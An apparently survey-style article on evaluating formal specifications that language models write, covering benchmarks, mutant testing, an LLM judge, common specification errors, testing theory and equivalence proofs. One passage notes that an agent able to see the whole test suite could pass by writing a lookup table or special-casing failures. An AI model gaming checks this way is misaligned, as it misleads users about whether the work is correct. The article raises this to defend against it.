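Contest problems and HumanEval exercises are self-contained, while most working code depends on other parts of a project. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested postconditions for 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. The models saw the code, the comment describing it, or both, and wrote postconditions that the program checks each time the method runs.

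Zhang and Zhai first ran each project's own tests with the postconditions switched on. If the original code never violated them, the postconditions weren't too strong for any case in those tests. They then replaced the method with each of its mutants, about 24 on average, and ran the tests again. To pass this stage, the postconditions had to catch every mutant. The researchers had already discarded mutants that passed the project's tests, so none of the remaining mutants was equivalent to the original.

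| Model | Attempts | Held for the original code | Also caught every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 82.2% | 29.2% |

The rows with five attempts count a method as a success if at least one attempt passed. Claude succeeds on more methods when specifications only have to hold for the original code, but GPT-5 succeeds on more when they must also catch every mutant. Of the first attempts that held for the original code, a third of Claude's and about half of GPT-5's also caught every mutant.

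Postconditions for methods that depend on the rest of their project were more often too weak. Averaged over five models, 9.0% of attempts passed both stages for Python methods that needed only the standard library, compared with 3.5% for other Python methods. For Java, the figures were 31.6% and 18.8%. When Claude saw only the code, its success rate also fell with method length, from 38.8% for methods of fewer than 20 lines to 7.6% for those of 40 lines or more.

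Zhang and Zhai read 50 postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude to find out why they failed on correct code. In 54%, the model had misused the specification language. In Java, for instance, a postcondition can use "old" to refer to a value from before the method ran, but models applied it to variables that didn't exist then. Another 34% required behavior that neither the code nor the comment supported.

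Including a short guide to the specification language in the prompt raised the share of Claude's first attempts that held for the original code from 62.9% to 81.4%. The share that also caught every mutant rose only from 20.7% to 28.3%, so the guide did little to make the postconditions more complete.

The researchers also read 50 cases in which a postcondition held for the original code but missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postcondition constrained the method's return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. In 34% of all the cases, this underconstrained value was something simple like a single number, so complicated data structures were often not the problem.

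### A model as the judge

It would be much cheaper to ask a language model whether a specification is right than to collect hundreds of test cases. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.3-Codex and the 527 specifications of its own that had compiled. The model saw the problem, a few of the official tests and the specification, and had to say whether the specification was correct:

| Judge's verdict | Passed the test suite | Failed the test suite |
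|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that failed the tests. For each of the 49, the suite contains a failing case that anyone can check.

The judge was still useful. According to the tests, 36% of all the specifications were wrong, compared with 14% of those the judge approved. This is an improvement for a new function with no test suite, but the error rate is far higher than a user would want before relying on a proof. A different model might judge better, since a model that checks its own specification may repeat its original misreading. Errors that both the judge and the test suite missed cannot appear in the table.

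### Recurring errors

The wrong specifications in these studies have a lot in common. Most of the published examples leave something out.

One problem in Verus-SpecGym gives n rectangles and asks for a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. The description guarantees that such a point exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both wrote preconditions that checked the number of rectangles and the range of their coordinates but left out this guarantee. As a result, their preconditions accepted three rectangles stacked one above another with gaps between them, although no point lies in two of them.

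Kimi K2.6 made the same kind of mistake on the problem of choosing four sticks that form a rectangle. Its precondition accepted 100 sticks of 100 different lengths. In LeetCode 34, Claude Opus 4.7 left out a more basic assumption, that the array is sorted, although its code used binary search.

Some specifications left out a rule that the output must satisfy. The stick problem asks for the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula that compares two rectangles by this ratio, but its postcondition never used the formula. The postcondition therefore accepted a rectangle with sides 9 and 15, whose ratio is about 17.1, although the sticks could also form a square with a ratio of 16. Kimi's postcondition required only that the four numbers form two equal pairs. For sticks of lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, it accepted 12, 12, 1 and 1, although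 no stick has length 12. It also accepted four sticks of length 0, and four of length −1.

Claude Opus 4.7's postcondition for LeetCode 34 required only that the answer have two entries. The program was correct, Verus accepted the proof, and every positive test passed. GPT-5.5 wrote a much better contract for the same problem, including the assumption that the array is sorted, but Verus rejected its proof. Anyone choosing between the two by verification alone would have picked Claude's contract, even though it barely constrained the answer.

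Another contest problem asks programs to split all the whole numbers in a range into pairs, where the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so every correct answer meets it and no positive test can expose the mistake. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the postcondition accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. Two competitors' programs had given that wrong answer on Codeforces.

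A method can change stored data as well as return a value, and postconditions written by language models sometimes fail to check all of that data. In one example from Zhang and Zhai, a model wrote postconditions for a method that sets up an object with several fields. The postconditions checked every field except "_points", so a mutant that stored the wrong value there passed. Of the 50 missed mutants that the researchers read, 16% survived because a postcondition left out part of an object's state.

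Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition for counting the points inside several circles rejected correct counts. It sorted and merged horizontal intervals, which in effect put a second solution to the problem inside the contract, and that solution had a bug. Claude Opus 4.6's simpler postcondition passed all the tests.

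## How much a passed test suite shows

Claude Opus 4.6's postcondition for the circles problem counts as correct because it gave the right verdict on every case in Verus-SpecGym's suite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's counts as wrong because it rejected a correct answer. The judgment that Gemini's is wrong is far more certain, because a single wrong verdict refutes a specification if the label on the case is right. No number of right verdicts can rule out a wrong one on an untested case.

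Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, likewise argued around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

### A postcondition that memorizes the tests

Here is an extreme example for the array task:

- If s = [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, the result must be [1,2,4,5].
- For every other input, any result is acceptable.

With the precondition k < size(s), this contract passes all five original array tests but is useless for anything else. A program that always returns [1,2,4,5] would verify against it.

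The same construction works for any finite suite, since a longer suite only needs a longer table. If the second line instead makes no result acceptable, the table is too strong rather than too weak, and it still passes. The two tables give opposite verdicts on every result for a valid input outside the suite. Test results alone therefore give no reason to prefer either verdict on an untested case, and any confidence must come from a belief about how the author wrote the specification. For example, a model that has read "remove the element at index k" and has never seen the tests has no reason to treat [1,2,3,4,5] as a special case.

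*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example from FVAPPS, a set of contest problems with Lean specifications that a language model wrote. In one problem, a politician can win each voter either by paying a price or by first winning a certain number of other voters, and the task is to find the lowest total cost of winning everyone. The specification states only that the answer is at least 0, that it is at most the sum of all the prices, that it is 0 if no voter requires any others first, and that it is 0 for one particular election with a single voter. The last statement is a test case written as a theorem. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four statements.

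### When tests are enough

Tests can amount to a proof if there are few enough cases to try them all. A function that takes two truth values and returns one has only eight possible input-output pairs. A function that takes one byte and returns another has 65,536, which a computer can check in an instant. But a function that takes an array of five 32-bit integers has about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to try even before counting the possible outputs.

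In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can still demonstrate the absence of errors for larger problems. The criterion for choosing the tests must be reliable, meaning that the suites it allows either all pass or all fail, and valid, meaning that if the program has an error, at least one of those suites reveals it. One passed suite then shows that the program has no errors, because an error would make at least one suite fail, and therefore all of them.

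It is hard to show that a criterion has both properties. For example, the criterion "use only arrays without repeated values" could be applied to the array contract with the extra clause that s[k] must not occur in the result. Every suite that meets this criterion passes, so the criterion is reliable for this contract, but it isn't valid because none of those suites reveals the error.

The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes later work on the idea. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements in general. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion meets at least one of them for any given program. The 1980 result is less useful than it sounds, because if a criterion isn't valid, every suite that satisfies it passes, and that alone makes the criterion reliable. Researchers then stopped looking for ideal criteria and turned to practical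 approximations.

In 1982, Budd and Angluin studied suites that only have to distinguish a program from a limited set of alternatives. Such a suite can be easy to build. Suppose we know that a model's precondition has the form k < size(s) + c for some integer c. If it accepts k = 4 on a five-element array, c is at least 0, and if it rejects k = 5, c is at most 0. Passing both tests therefore proves that the precondition is correct.

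As with the students' mistakes in Alloy, though, such a small suite works only if the tester knows the possible errors in advance, and a tester could not reasonably have guessed the lookup table.

### The arithmetic of random tests

No test suite can rule out every error, but passing one may show that errors are rare. Suppose a specification gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of all cases, and a tester draws n cases independently at random. The probability that all n miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if a postcondition accepts one in ten wrong outputs, a suite of 29 random wrong outputs misses the error about 5% of the time.

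Working backwards gives an upper bound on p. After n passes and no failures, the 95% bound is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Any larger p would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. The table gives the bound for the median problem in each benchmark, if its cases were a random sample:

| Benchmark | Correct outputs | Bound on share rejected | Wrong outputs | Bound on share accepted |
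|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 5 | 45% | 12 | 22% |
| Verus-SpecGym | 93 | 3.2% | 29 | 10% |
| VeriContest | 268.5 | 1.1% | 2,610 | 0.11% |

(VERINA's 12 negative tests include a few invalid inputs.)

One reason these bounds don't carry over to the real suites is that the cases aren't independent. Xie and colleagues made about ten wrong outputs from each correct one, so VeriContest's 2,610 negative tests use only about 270 inputs. If an error depends on the input, ten wrong outputs for the same input may be little more useful than one, and the bound goes back up to about 1.1%. The five array tests all use [1,2,3,4,5], so for an error that depends on the array they are a sample of one, and the bound is 95%.

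The value of p also depends on where the cases come from. Suppose a tester checks the contract that forbids s[k] in the result, using arrays of five random integers. If the integers range from 0 to 9, the value at position k occurs again in about 34% of the arrays, and 12 positive tests miss the error only 0.6% of the time. If they range over a million values, even 2,610 positive tests miss it 99% of the time. If the tester uses only arrays without repeated values, the tests will never find it. A bound on p therefore means little unless the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. None of the three benchmarks drew its cases to resemble those inputs.

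A postcondition can also have a serious error when p is small. For [10,20,30,40,50] with k = 2, the postcondition that allows any one element to be missing accepts four wrong outputs. There are about 1.6 billion four-element arrays of integers from −100 to 100, so random outputs would almost never expose the error. But a program that removes the wrong element always returns one of those four outputs, so the verifier accepts the program. The share of random wrong outputs that a postcondition accepts is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to accept a wrong program.

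Good testers deliberately choose cases rather than sampling at random. Codeforces hacks and VeriContest's flawed programs focus on mistakes that people and models tend to make, so 29 of them may be worth far more than 29 random outputs. The formula can't be used to calculate how much more, because it has no term for how well a case was chosen.

### Diminishing returns

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many of their tests they had needed. For each specification that failed the full suite, they calculated the probability that it would also have failed a smaller suite. The smaller suite keeps at most m random cases from each of four groups: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs.

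Suppose a specification gives the right verdict on P of the T cases in a group, and the smaller suite keeps k of them. The probability of catching the specification with that group is

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k),

where C(P, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from P. For example, if a postcondition accepts 3 of 29 wrong outputs, a random selection of 10 exposes it 73% of the time. To combine the groups, Agarwal and colleagues treated the four selections as independent.

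In most groups, the first few dozen cases caught nearly everything that the full suite caught. Correct outputs took longest, and for some models the detection probability kept rising until about 50 to 75 cases, which suggests a wider variety of edge cases. Every specification passes when there are no tests, but the models' scores fell sharply with the first few cases and changed little after 25 to 50.

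Part of this flattening is an artifact of the calculation, because half of the problems have 12 invalid inputs or fewer, and raising the limit above 12 adds none for them. Valid inputs are about as plentiful as correct outputs, but their curve still flattened sooner, so the difference in variety between those two groups is probably real.

A more serious limit is that the calculation includes only wrong specifications that the full suite caught, so it leaves out any whose errors no case exposes. The curves are good evidence that more cases from the same sources would catch few more wrong specifications, but they can't show how many those sources miss.

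Adding a different kind of test case can matter more than adding many of the same kind. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by 19 points when Agarwal and colleagues added negative cases, well after adding more valid inputs had largely stopped changing the score.

### What a verifier found after the tests passed

A separate experiment, in *Beyond Postconditions*, shows how large the effect of a missing kind of case can be. Richter and Wehrheim had three models write specifications for HumanEval+, which averages 775 tests per problem. They first checked each specification against the reference program on those tests, then ran CrossHair on the specification and program together. CrossHair treats a Python program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to search for values that make an assertion fail.

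The models wrote either a postcondition alone or a full contract with a precondition:

| Model | Postcondition alone: passed tests | Postcondition alone: passed CrossHair | Full contract: passed tests | Full contract: passed CrossHair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 86.6% | 13.0% | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 11.5% | 73.6% | 66.7% |

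For GPT-4o's postconditions, the pass rate fell from 75.9% to 13.4%. A specification failed this check only if CrossHair found a violation within 60 seconds, and an inconclusive search counted as a pass. Verifiers often fail to prove true statements, but such failures could not have caused this drop. A stronger tool would find more violations and make the drop larger.

The two checks gave different results because they used different inputs. The HumanEval+ tests contain only valid inputs, whereas CrossHair could try any input of the right type. In one problem, the program returns the largest prime factor of n, and the reference precondition requires n to be greater than 1 and not prime. GPT's postcondition held on every test, but CrossHair reported a failure for n = 1. Between 75.8% and 82.0% of the specifications without a written precondition failed because they allowed inputs that the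 reference precondition excludes.

Asking for a full contract removed most of the gap, leaving 7 to 8 points. Even then, 10.4% to 12.4% of the contracts had a precondition that allowed an invalid input. When Richter and Wehrheim added the reference precondition to every contract, between 70.6% and 84.0% passed CrossHair, only slightly below the results on the tests. So on valid inputs, the tests had missed few errors that CrossHair could find in a minute, though there may be others that it couldn't find.

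The errors in this comparison are preconditions that are too weak and postconditions that are too strong. Both usually make the proof of a correct program fail, so a user would probably notice them. To look for postconditions that are too weak, Richter and Wehrheim tested whether contracts caught buggy programs, with a median of 55 per problem. In this test, a contract can score lower because the verifier fails to find an input that triggers a bug. Of GPT-4o's full contracts that had passed CrossHair, 31.4% caught every buggy program when the researchers supplied such inputs. Only 25.2% did when CrossHair had to find the inputs itself, because it sometimes failed to find them.

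A verifier can also find a case that random tests would almost never include. One program in a second benchmark approximates the square root of c to within a tolerance eps. The models' postcondition required the square of the result to differ from c by less than eps. CrossHair tried c = 2 and eps = 0.25, for which the reference program returns 1.5. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which differs from c by exactly eps, so the postcondition rejects the result. The developer has to decide whether to make a small correction to the program or to its description.

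### Coverage, visible tests and shared misreadings

When a specification passes VERINA's tests but the evaluator has no proof, the evaluator reports that it "might hold". Ye and colleagues call passing the tests strong empirical evidence, partly because their suites run every line of the reference programs. But line coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and a specification can be wrong about something that no line handles. For example, the early postcondition for LeetCode 34 accepted −9 as a position in an array. A correct program never returns −9 and has no line for that case, so a suite can reach full coverage without testing it.

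Coverage is still a sensible minimum. Programs often have separate branches for an empty list or an absent value, and specifications tend to go wrong in the same places. A tester with a reference specification can also write tests to cover each of its clauses, as the original array tests do. Such tests can't catch an extra clause in the generated specification, since the reference has no matching clause.

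A model can also fit its specification to tests it has seen. An agent that can read the whole suite could pass by writing a lookup table or, less blatantly, by adding a special case after each failure. The usual precaution is to hide most of the tests, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

Hidden tests lose some of their value if someone uses them repeatedly to choose among specifications. Suppose each wrong specification has a 5% chance of passing. If a model writes ten wrong ones independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and the user will keep one that passes. Checking the chosen specification against a fresh set of tests avoids this problem, if there are enough good test cases to split into two sets.

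Hiding every test also has a drawback, because examples help a model understand what the user wants. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER's problems in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They gave three AI agents first a bare description and then a prompt with writing guidelines, example uses and test cases. The number of defensible specifications rose for all three agents, from 147 to 157 out of 161 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the second prompt added more than test cases, the tests may explain only part of the increase.

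Hidden tests don't help if their author misread the requirement in the same way as the model. Reference specifications can contain the same misreading, which is harder to spot in a formula than in a test case such as [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2.

### Keeping tests beside proofs

This difference in readability is central to the case for continued testing. Keles argues in the December 2025 post "Test, don't (just) verify" that tests and proofs support different kinds of claim. A failed test supports the claim that the program goes wrong on at least one input, and it comes with a bug report that a person can read and reproduce. A proof supports a claim about all inputs. A machine can check the proof, but people still have to check the definitions, the model of the program or processor, and the prover itself. A mistake in any of these can undermine the whole result.

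Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties that were proved. When proofs took years, readers could rely on peer review and the researchers' reputations. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what reviewers can examine.

The argument is strongest for tests that fail. A passed suite is also a list of readable cases, but agreeing with all of them confirms only those cases. Keles doesn't claim otherwise and proposes using both methods.

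Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers gave a translation model a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model wrote it as a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean can prove it. Trying to write even one positive test would have exposed the problem, because the test needs a value for x and none exists.

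They also recommend differential fuzzing when the formal model of a program can run. The tester compiles the model, runs it and the original program on the same generated inputs, and compares the results. This takes little effort and can find translation errors that a proof about the model would miss, but it doesn't prove that the model and the program are equivalent.

### Proving equivalence with a reference

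Others see tests as a substitute until provers improve. The current version of VERINA's evaluator first has a language model try to prove each of the four implications between the generated specification and the reference, and uses the tests only when that fails. According to Sosso and colleagues, the prover rarely determines whether an implication holds. Ye and colleagues expect advances in theorem proving to provide stronger guarantees.

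Thakur and colleagues left tests out of CLEVER's main score because tests cover only some inputs. CLEVER has 161 HumanEval problems in Lean. The model writes a specification without seeing the reference specification, then must prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025, no system completed all the steps for more than one problem, which was adding two integers. The reference for that problem is written as result − x − y = 0 so that a model can't just copy the sum.

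Provers have improved a great deal since then. With newer models, better tools and more time, the best agent in the audit by Sosso and colleagues completed 59 problems. Proof was no longer the main obstacle. In Claude Opus 4.6's first run, 59 of its specifications were provably equivalent to the reference. Only 4 of the other 102 timed out, and in 66 cases Claude attributed the mismatch to an error in the reference alone.

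Claude was mostly right. The audit found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it. In 48 of the 80, the author had made a slip in expressing the idea in Lean, and in 21 the author had misinterpreted the description.

Proving a program correct didn't reliably reveal these errors. For 34 of the flawed references, Claude still wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. This happened more often when the flaw made the specification too weak.

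The most common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". In the array task, the specification would then require "k < size(s), and the three clauses hold" for every input. With k = 5 on a five-element array, that statement is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification.

Such a slip can also make an equivalence proof meaningless. CLEVER's theorem states that any program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. No program meets the faulty array specification on all inputs, and none meets "k < size(s), and the result is [99]" either, so the theorem is true and the two count as equivalent. The positive test with the output [1,2,4,5] distinguishes them, because for k = 2 the first specification accepts that output and the second rejects it. Claude proved two such meaningless equivalences during the audit. Sosso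 and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed other reasonable readings, and Claude never chose the same one as the reference. Most of the mismatches that the audit classified concerned the boundary between valid and invalid inputs. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading helped little. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 matched a reference. A better prover can't fix this, because the specifications differ. A test suite can leave out the disputed inputs and score a model on the rest, but an equivalence proof has to cover every input.

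Automated tests haven't done well on CLEVER's faulty references either. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that ran the specifications on many generated inputs and flagged 18 of them, so it missed at least 62 of the 80 faulty references. The study mainly found postconditions that were too weak. Comparing each reference with an independently written specification exposed many more errors, including some that neither the original reviewers nor the generated tests had caught.
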